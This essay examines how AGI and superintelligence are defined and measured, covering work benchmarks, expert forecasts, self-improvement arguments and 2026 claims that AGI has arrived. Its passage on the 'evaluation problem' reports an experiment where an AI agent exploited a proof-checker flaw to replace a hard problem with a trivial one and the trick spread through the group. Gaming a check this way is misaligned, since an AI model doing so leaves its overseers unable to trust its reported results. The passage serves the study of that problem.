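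The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The experts judged its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The score counts ties as well as wins, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If the experts called one comparison in five a tie, for example, an equally good model would win 40%, lose 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6%, was therefore more than 2.4 percentage points short of equalling the professionals. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work came from a machine. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, for instance, and Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name.

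*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reported a far lower result. The study used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small computer games. On average, the projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many of the failed attempts had damaged files, left out parts of the work or looked amateurish.

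Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand some of his tasks to AI models. They failed all of them, though he expected models to succeed by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to other regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and graders applied the standards they expect of colleagues. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average.

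In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored almost the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

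### Why the scores disagree

A model can score 82% without completing any task to the required standard. If each task has ten requirements and a model meets eight of them every time, it averages 80%, but an employer who needs all ten gets no finished work. Epoch's average includes partial credit, while the Remote Labor Index counts only projects that a client would accept. GDPval measures whether the work is at least as good as a professional's, which may itself have faults.

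The freelance projects were also longer, taking on average about four times as long as the GDPval tasks. If we imagine such a project as four GDPval tasks in a row, with a 47.6% chance of success at each and no way to correct mistakes, the chance of completing all four is 0.476<sup>4</sup>, or about 5%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two tests use different kinds of work, and a good worker notices and fixes mistakes along the way. But it shows that scores of 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects are less contradictory than they look.

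GDPval's requests also include all the necessary background, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which files matter. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less background. McCarthy would have recognised the problem, since somebody has already decided what is relevant in each GDPval task. Epoch's tasks leave more of that decision to the model. GDPval also excludes physical work, work that depends on talking to other people, and work that requires private data or a company's own software.

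Some of the models' failures had little to do with professional skill. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them with a prompt that told the model to check its work and look at the finished pages. This and other general instructions raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. It is reasonable to count the improvement, since an employer could write the same prompt, but a test of work then partly measures how well somebody has set up the model, as the ARC-AGI games do.

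The choice of occupations can change which model comes first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake. Because the most advanced models are too expensive for many tasks, they prefer to test models where they expect the largest effects. Their 206 tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and financial trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they called it bad at software engineering, and on Epoch's work it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2. GDPx may help somebody decide which expensive model to buy, but it cannot show whether machines outperform people at *most* valuable work, because it leaves out much of that work.

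### Every task or every occupation?

The wording of a definition also affects when experts expect machines to meet it. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

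The two dates are 69 years apart. But occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do everything a surgeon or a lorry driver does, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The questions were about what would be feasible, so respondents had no reason to add decades for laws or slow-moving employers. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group was simply more optimistic.

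The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before answering about all occupations, people considered several particular ones and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may notice difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. People may also think of a task as short and well defined, like those in GDPval, and of an occupation as closer to Epoch's work, where part of the job is finding out what to do.

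The forecasts also changed between surveys. The previous year's survey put the corresponding dates at 2060 and 2164, so the first moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier in a single year. AI has progressed considerably since 2023, so neither date from that year's survey is a good guide to what the same people would say in 2026. The gap between the two 2023 dates still shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

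Definitions of AGI vary at least as much as those two questions. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's definition as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a person or better, which leaves out physical work such as dishwashing and roofing and no longer requires the machine to outperform anyone. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, also leaves out physical work, but requires expert-level automation of the vast majority of the rest, including projects that take months. It also cites a definition that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in 2025, based on the world economy growing 10% a year, which would double it in a little over seven years. A machine could meet Fortune's version and neither of the others, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little without a definition.

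### Paid work as a yardstick

The definition has advantages. People outside AI can understand it, and it doesn't require anyone to settle whether a machine thinks, understands or resembles a human brain. It also measures something that matters to them, because a machine that does most paid work would change almost everybody's life, which a perfect score on a set of puzzles may not do. Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist who quotes Nilsson's article, fears that such machines could concentrate power and leave people without it no way to improve their position. A government that shares this concern should want to know how much work machines can do.

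Counting the people who still have jobs is not enough to show whether machines can outperform them, because law and custom keep some people at work. A machine might read X-rays better than any radiologist and still do none of the work in a country where a doctor must sign every report. The Foresight Institute adds an argument from trade, David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage*. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour away from the operating theatre. Similarly, people could keep working alongside machines that outperformed them at everything, as long as the machines had more valuable things to do, although comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their wages would be enough to live on.

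Economic statistics also respond slowly to new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because businesses had to reorganise around them. If AGI means a machine that *can* do the work, it might exist long before growth or employment figures changed. Nilsson avoided this problem by testing for the capability to automate jobs. His answer is right, but it gives up much of what made paid work attractive as a measure. The number of cashiers a country employs is easy to look up, but finding out how many a machine could replace requires an experiment like GDPval, whose designers have to make choices about tasks, judges and background.

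Defining the goal as paid work also leaves out much of what people do. The economist Arthur Pigou observed that if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her wages, national income falls, though she does the same housework. Similarly, a machine that could help a nurse's patients would be doing economically valuable work, but one that could help her look after her own father would not. The definition also weights paid work by wages, so in the economy of 100 workers, replacing one surgeon counts for as much as replacing ten cashiers. That may be reasonable for measuring income, but it has little to do with which job requires more general intelligence, since a cashier may have to calm an angry customer, recognise a forged banknote and find a lost child's parents.

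The most important objection for AGI is that specialised machines could satisfy the definition. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines now do most of that work far better than people can, so at the prices and occupations of 1800, machines already outperform people at most economically valuable work. No one thinks a combine harvester has general intelligence, but the charter's requirement of high autonomy excludes only harvesters that need a driver. The definition would need Nilsson's other condition, that people can teach the same machine a different job, to exclude self-driving ones.

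## Superintelligence

A *superintelligence* is a machine that far outperforms people in nearly every domain, though definitions differ about whom it must outperform and by how much. A machine that is only slightly better than people at most paid work would not qualify. For decades, mostly a few mathematicians, philosophers and futurists took the idea seriously, and many of them came to see such a machine as a danger. Since 2023, several well-funded AI companies have said they intend to build one.

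### Whom the machine has to beat

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. He called this an *intelligence explosion*.

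Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote in his first sentence, quoted on organism.earth, that human survival depended on it. He is famous for remarking that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but writers often leave out his condition, quoted on the reading site Bookmate, that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual modern meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. It could be a computer, a network of computers or living tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded them because he did not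 consider them intellects and because they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

*AI as IA* quotes a similar definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, such as a chess program that beats everyone but can do nothing else.

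In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average person, and *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour, so a machine could be superintelligent whether or not it had a mind. He did not count speed, so an average human mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would still be AI, not AI+.

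Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person at most mental tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough minimum, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it should be perhaps ten times faster. For a group of 30,000, that means doing better in one year than the experts do with 300,000 years of combined labour.

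Without the date, people could in theory use new technology to build a superintelligence, ask it for the answer and so match any machine. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent when help from a large group of people no longer improved its results. They rejected this definition because it might be much stricter, and because people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

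None of the four definitions counts the protein program AlphaFold as a superintelligence. They also exclude a large firm, though for different reasons. They differ on whether a million copies of one human-level system would qualify.

| Definition | AlphaFold | A large firm | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No, it has one skill | No, it isn't a machine | Only if they work as one machine that far surpasses the best people |
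| Bostrom | No, except in its own domain | No, it isn't an intellect | Only if they form a single intellect |
| Chalmers | No, it has one skill | No, it isn't as far above its cleverest employee as she is above a mouse | Not through speed or numbers alone |
| Genewein and colleagues | No, it has one skill | No, it is the kind of group a machine has to beat | Yes, if together they beat large groups of experts |

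The copies matter most in practice, because anyone who has one such program can run more of them. At ten times human speed, a million copies would do ten million person-years of work in a year, over thirty times as much as the 30,000 experts do in ten. That might be enough to check a country's tax returns, which are millions of separate jobs, but it might not help prove a theorem if no copy can come up with the necessary idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from strong young players.

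Genewein and colleagues think that human groups gain mainly by dividing up work and combining different specialities. Copies of an AI system can divide up work, but nobody knows how much near-identical systems can gain from specialising. On the other hand, Bostrom's complaint about the scientific community would not apply to copies that shared their memories and gave a single answer.

### Who wants to build it

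One organisation had already adopted the goal in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was mostly self-educated, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *singularity* is a loose name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion might cause. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the charity's official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having goals that would lead the machine to benefit people. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reports that the charity's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the goal of the whole field as understanding intelligence and creating a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind", though few professors would have put it that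 way at the time.

The charity was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the encyclopedia article of that name, Yudkowsky founded the charity to accelerate AI, but it has concentrated on the risks since 2005. In a later statement of its views, MIRI said it wanted to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good. It expected danger from indifference more than from malice, since a machine with other goals might use up resources that people need to survive. Bostrom's book brought similar arguments to a much wider audience.

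OpenAI's leaders at first described superintelligence in much the same way. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a statement on how to govern superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, which is close to Google DeepMind's later standard. They suggested that the world might need an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. That July OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, which had four years to learn how to control such systems. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

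In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He described tools that would speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people could do alone. By June he was calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company, and that month he announced that "the takeoff has started" (quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

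In June 2024, Sutskever and two partners founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. They said that its one goal and one product would be a safe superintelligence, but did not say how they would recognise one. Sutskever explained that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in the moderation of online content.

Meta gathered its AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg described "personal superintelligence" as an assistant that knows its users well and helps them achieve whatever they want. He contrasted it with a centrally controlled superintelligence that would automate all valuable work. His description mainly concerns who directs the machine and doesn't specify how far it must surpass people.

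Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, a month after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI alone. The team's head, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and stay within set limits. He preferred systems built for particular problems and expected early success in medical diagnosis. A machine that diagnosed better than any doctor but did nothing else would be a domain-specific superintelligence in Bostrom's terms, but Genewein and colleagues would not count it as a superintelligence.

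By late 2026 some campaigners wanted governments to ban superintelligence. Meta and OpenAI still aimed to build it, but OpenAI was worried again, as it had been in 2023, and was asking its rivals to agree on limits.

### Is human ability a limit?

A company that aims at superintelligence has to assume that AI will not stall at about the human level. Chalmers argues that it probably won't, because most ways of building a human-level machine would be easy to extend. If engineers reached that level with a learning algorithm, they could improve the algorithm or train the machine for longer. He admits that some methods can't be extended this way. A more faithful simulation of a brain is only a better copy of the same brain, and improving the act of reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children. But he sees little reason to think that nothing could be more intelligent than people. Chess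 and Go programs surpassed the best human players without stalling at their level.

Those programs could learn by playing against themselves, because the rules of the game determine who has won. Language models learn first from what people have written, which may limit them in two ways. Developers could run out of good text, perhaps before 2030. A system trained on human concepts may also be unable to form new ones, a limit that Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls the *abstraction barrier*. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that the model would develop general relativity.

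They reply that models can make new training data by working on a problem for a long time and then learning from their best answers, much as the game programs did. Models can also learn in simulations or by acting in the world. In mathematics, learning from their own answers has taken models well beyond their original training data, as their proofs of open problems show. This is harder where no computer can check the answer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that much recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, and that performance elsewhere may level off. Genewein and colleagues think that even if individual systems stalled near the human level, large groups of them might not.

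This second argument depends on the advantages of software. An AI system can read several books in seconds. Its owner can pause it, move it to a faster computer or, as Gubrud recognized, copy it along with everything it has learned.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that speed would help as much as this suggests. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. Genewein and colleagues agree that experiments on living things, chip manufacturing and other physical work would limit even very fast digital researchers, though better researchers might need fewer experiments. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for a factory, infinitely fast thinkers would still need 10 days, but the project would be ten times faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that a tenfold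 speedup of AI research would fit a decade of development into a year.

### Machines that improve machines

Most predictions of a sudden leap past human ability rely on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea in this form to Yudkowsky, who reserved the term for changes that make a system better at improving itself, not just better at its tasks. An intelligence explosion might follow if such changes kept building on one another.

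Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of improvement, by analogy with human history, and not all of them require a system to rewrite its own program. The first is like genetic evolution and consists of better code, chips and designs. The second is like culture, because one generation of AI can leave proofs, tools and training data for the next to learn from. The third comes from specialisation, which frees computing power for a larger group with more specialists. Weak versions of the process already exist. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%.

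Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion would follow if each increase in intelligence brought a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. A single saving of 1% would not be enough. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But he concedes that returns might diminish. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

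Thorstad thinks diminishing returns are much more likely. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad attributes this decline to the problems themselves, which AI researchers would also face. He adds that rapid growth usually ends. A well-known 1960 model fitted past population figures but predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

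Thorstad also finds the evidence for Chalmers's premise thin. Chalmers had compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person to show that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the result. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

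In his 2014 version of the argument, Bostrom calculates how fast a machine's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of improving it further. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and goes to infinity after eighteen. Thorstad accepts that some early improvements could be quick, such as giving a machine a library to read, but sees no reason why improvement would stay quick long enough for the argument to hold.

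Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings that rank chess players. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning grow tenfold each decade. This doesn't prove that intelligence will explode, since a defender of the explosion can't simply choose the scale that favors their view either. Chalmers had already admitted that his argument would fail on some scales.

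Ord therefore asks whether growth could run away on any reasonable scale. Many models of self-improvement use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *A* is the system's capability, the left side is how fast it is rising, and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date. With *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting capability of 1, for example, it reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinity after exactly one year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, but the equation might describe part of the rise.

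He also shows that the equation overstates how easily such a runaway could happen, because it ignores the *generation time*, the time AI needs to produce its successor. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined machines that doubled their speed after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. But if no generation can take less than a month, the speed would be doubling once a month after less than four years. That is still very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Some improvements to the software around a model take seconds, whereas better training methods take months and new machines for making chips can take decades. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over the research, continue at a fast but constant rate, and then level off, possibly far below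 the limits of intelligence.

A shortage of computing power could slow progress even sooner. If researchers must test their ideas in large experiments, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which is above 1 if one can readily replace the other and close to 0 if they are useful only together. Their basic model gave 2.58, which makes a software-driven explosion plausible. A second model, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current AI models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make an explosion unlikely. Both results come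 from the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, so their study doesn't settle the dispute.

A self-improving system also needs a reliable way to tell whether it has improved. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem*, and they think it may be one of the most serious practical barriers. In one experiment they describe, AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference, and one agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents denounced it and organised a boycott. If engineers used such scores to select the next generation, they could end up with agents that are better at cheating rather than at mathematics. AI can help to design and run tests, but nobody yet has a good test of general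 ability beyond the human level.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Early results may not settle the question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations don't imply lasting acceleration, and Ord proves a similar result for his models.

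Thorstad's case is strong against the claim that machines will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but much weaker against superintelligence itself, which could arrive slowly. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

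### Four pathways and a growth rate

Recursive self-improvement is one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could also continue *scaling*, with larger models, more data and more computing power. This is the only pathway with a long enough record to support forecasts, though nobody knows which new abilities a given increase will bring. Developers could instead find a *new paradigm*, such as a different kind of network or hardware, but such a discovery is almost impossible to predict. Superintelligence could also emerge from *groups* of AGI systems organised like companies or markets. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so such a company might need few layers of management. The four pathways can operate together. A new design from self-improving AI could make scaling cheaper, and cheaper systems could form larger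 groups.

All four benefit from growth in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm does the same job with a third of the calculation, the same chips count as three times as many. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates based on roughly the past decade or longer. Hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

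1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. An owner who can run one copy of a system today could then run 10 billion copies, which is more than the number of people alive.

They call the estimate conservative but stress that each factor is uncertain and that the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller. They cite another estimate that puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise annual growth in effective compute to a factor of 22.5. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept their original values, annual growth would be a factor of 4.5. Over five years, effective compute would grow by a factor of almost six million at the higher rate and about 1,800 at the lower one.

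Spending will probably be the first factor to slow. If companies spent $500 billion on computing in one year and increased that 2.5-fold every year, they would be spending about $49 trillion a year after five years, roughly two-fifths of today's world economy. Genewein and colleagues list this as a bottleneck, but note that income from AI could pay for some of the growth. Even without higher spending, they expect the cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

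They use the same growth rate to answer the objection that research gets harder. Sustaining the pace of progress in computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At tenfold growth a year, a laboratory could run eighteen times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. But much of the tenfold growth comes from better algorithms and chips, which are products of research. If that research became much harder, the growth rate would fall, so they partly assume what they need to show.

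More computing power may not bring a proportional increase in ability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability would also grow tenfold if it rises in proportion, but it would rise by only one equal step a year if each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can say for certain which pattern, if either, will hold. They also doubt that today's methods are enough without additions such as continual learning, which would let a system keep learning while people use it.

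The last bottleneck Genewein and colleagues describe is political, because governments could deliberately slow AI development after a serious accident or a public backlash. They think economic and military competition might override this restraint, since a country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals.

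## Whether AGI has already been reached

All four of those pathways start from AGI, and some researchers and executives say AI has already reached it. They began saying so in 2023, about models much weaker than those of 2026. They define AGI differently, so one of them can be right and another wrong about the same machine.

### Claims from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They thought the model could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI. Their definition of intelligence came from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience.

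"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on unusual tasks to make it hard for the model to rely on remembered answers. One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to spread the weight. Another was to change one number on the left of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the total became 99. A person can try a few numbers and find that the 4 should be a 7. GPT-4 produced its answer word by word without trying anything out first, and got it wrong. It lacked at least two of the abilities in the paper's chosen definition of intelligence, planning and learning from experience, so "sparks" was a fair word for what it showed.

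That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim with fewer reservations. They compared the language models of the day with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but programmable for any calculation. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that they relied on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them for. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. For example, knowing that glass breaks helps a model continue a sentence about a glass falling on a stone floor. Their definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a model could qualify while doing most things badly.

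In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models are AGI by a more demanding standard. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and required it to perform well across a wide range of tasks.

The executives spoke around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman said that people might look back and decide that somebody had created AGI at about this time, and "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that a journalist at a press briefing before the launch asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract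 and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more on the way (Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had already made the same declaration once that year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he pointed to the popularity of AI agents the first time. Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong, but neither he nor Brockman gave a definition of AGI that anyone could check.

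OpenAI tied Astra's launch to its charter's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, and claimed to have probably met it. But the score it emphasised was on puzzle games, and EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 report on Astra's results that OpenAI gave no score for the model on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work.

### Breadth without perfection

Chen and colleagues make the best case that AGI exists. People are the clearest example of general intelligence, and nobody is good at everything. A brilliant physicist may be unable to write a sonnet or follow a conversation in Thai. General intelligence therefore requires breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, with more than superficial ability in each, but not perfection or mastery of every subject.

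We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines in the same way and expect no more of them than we expect of a person. Many proposed tests require much more. No individual could do every job on Nilsson's list, and hardly anyone has made a revolutionary scientific discovery, yet we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence.

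Johnson, in an account published by the University of California, describes three levels of evidence for the breadth of machines' abilities. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and they regard the third as superhuman and unnecessary for AGI.

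For the first level, Johnson cites a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge spoke to a person and a machine for five minutes and had to decide which was the human. GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing predicted a machine would do in the year 2000. But the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and without that instruction judges chose it only 36% of the time.

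The argument is persuasive against anyone who requires AGI to be infallible, but weaker where Chen and colleagues decide which human abilities count. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who responded in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what people can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. The paper argues that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence, and that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. Both examples show that something can be intelligent without moving, but not that a machine can do almost everything people do if it has never had to navigate a physical space such as a kitchen.

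They similarly concede that language models do not form independent goals, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle could be intelligent but could not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy. Their argument therefore cannot support the company's claim without further evidence.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects inferring intelligence from behaviour altogether. He argues that a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test but would not be intelligent. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that people have spent years making imitation apples. Similarly, he argues, knowing that engineers trained a program to reproduce human writing should make us more careful about treating its writing as proof of intelligence.

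Maudlin is right that the same words can be weaker evidence from a machine than from a person. But this matters most to someone who wants to know whether the machine has a mind. To find out what the machine can do, an employer or a government can give it new tasks. If it keeps succeeding at them, it has the relevant ability, however it works.

### Data, memory and creativity

Joscha Bach, a long-standing AGI researcher, objects to how much data and computing the machines need to reach this breadth. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet, or use vast amounts of computing for simple questions. Bennett, who defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, similarly considers the data and energy that models require to be the main bottlenecks.

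Language models learn from far more text than people do. A thirteen-year-old has probably heard or read around 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. The difference in energy use is smaller for simple questions. In 2025 Altman said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, about what a 20-watt human brain uses in a minute. Long reasoning tasks use far more.

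Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both had to learn a different game, most people would expect the one who learned chess in a year to do better. General intelligence is supposed to help with new games too. Chollet based his definition on this difference.

Bach's standard is stricter than human level, because he wants a system that has read far less than people and learns much better than they do. Astra, using OpenAI's adapter, also needed fewer actions than the median successful player on nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 levels. It had needed an immense amount of training, but it could then learn a small new game quickly. Bach's objection therefore applies better to how developers produce these systems than to what the systems do afterwards.

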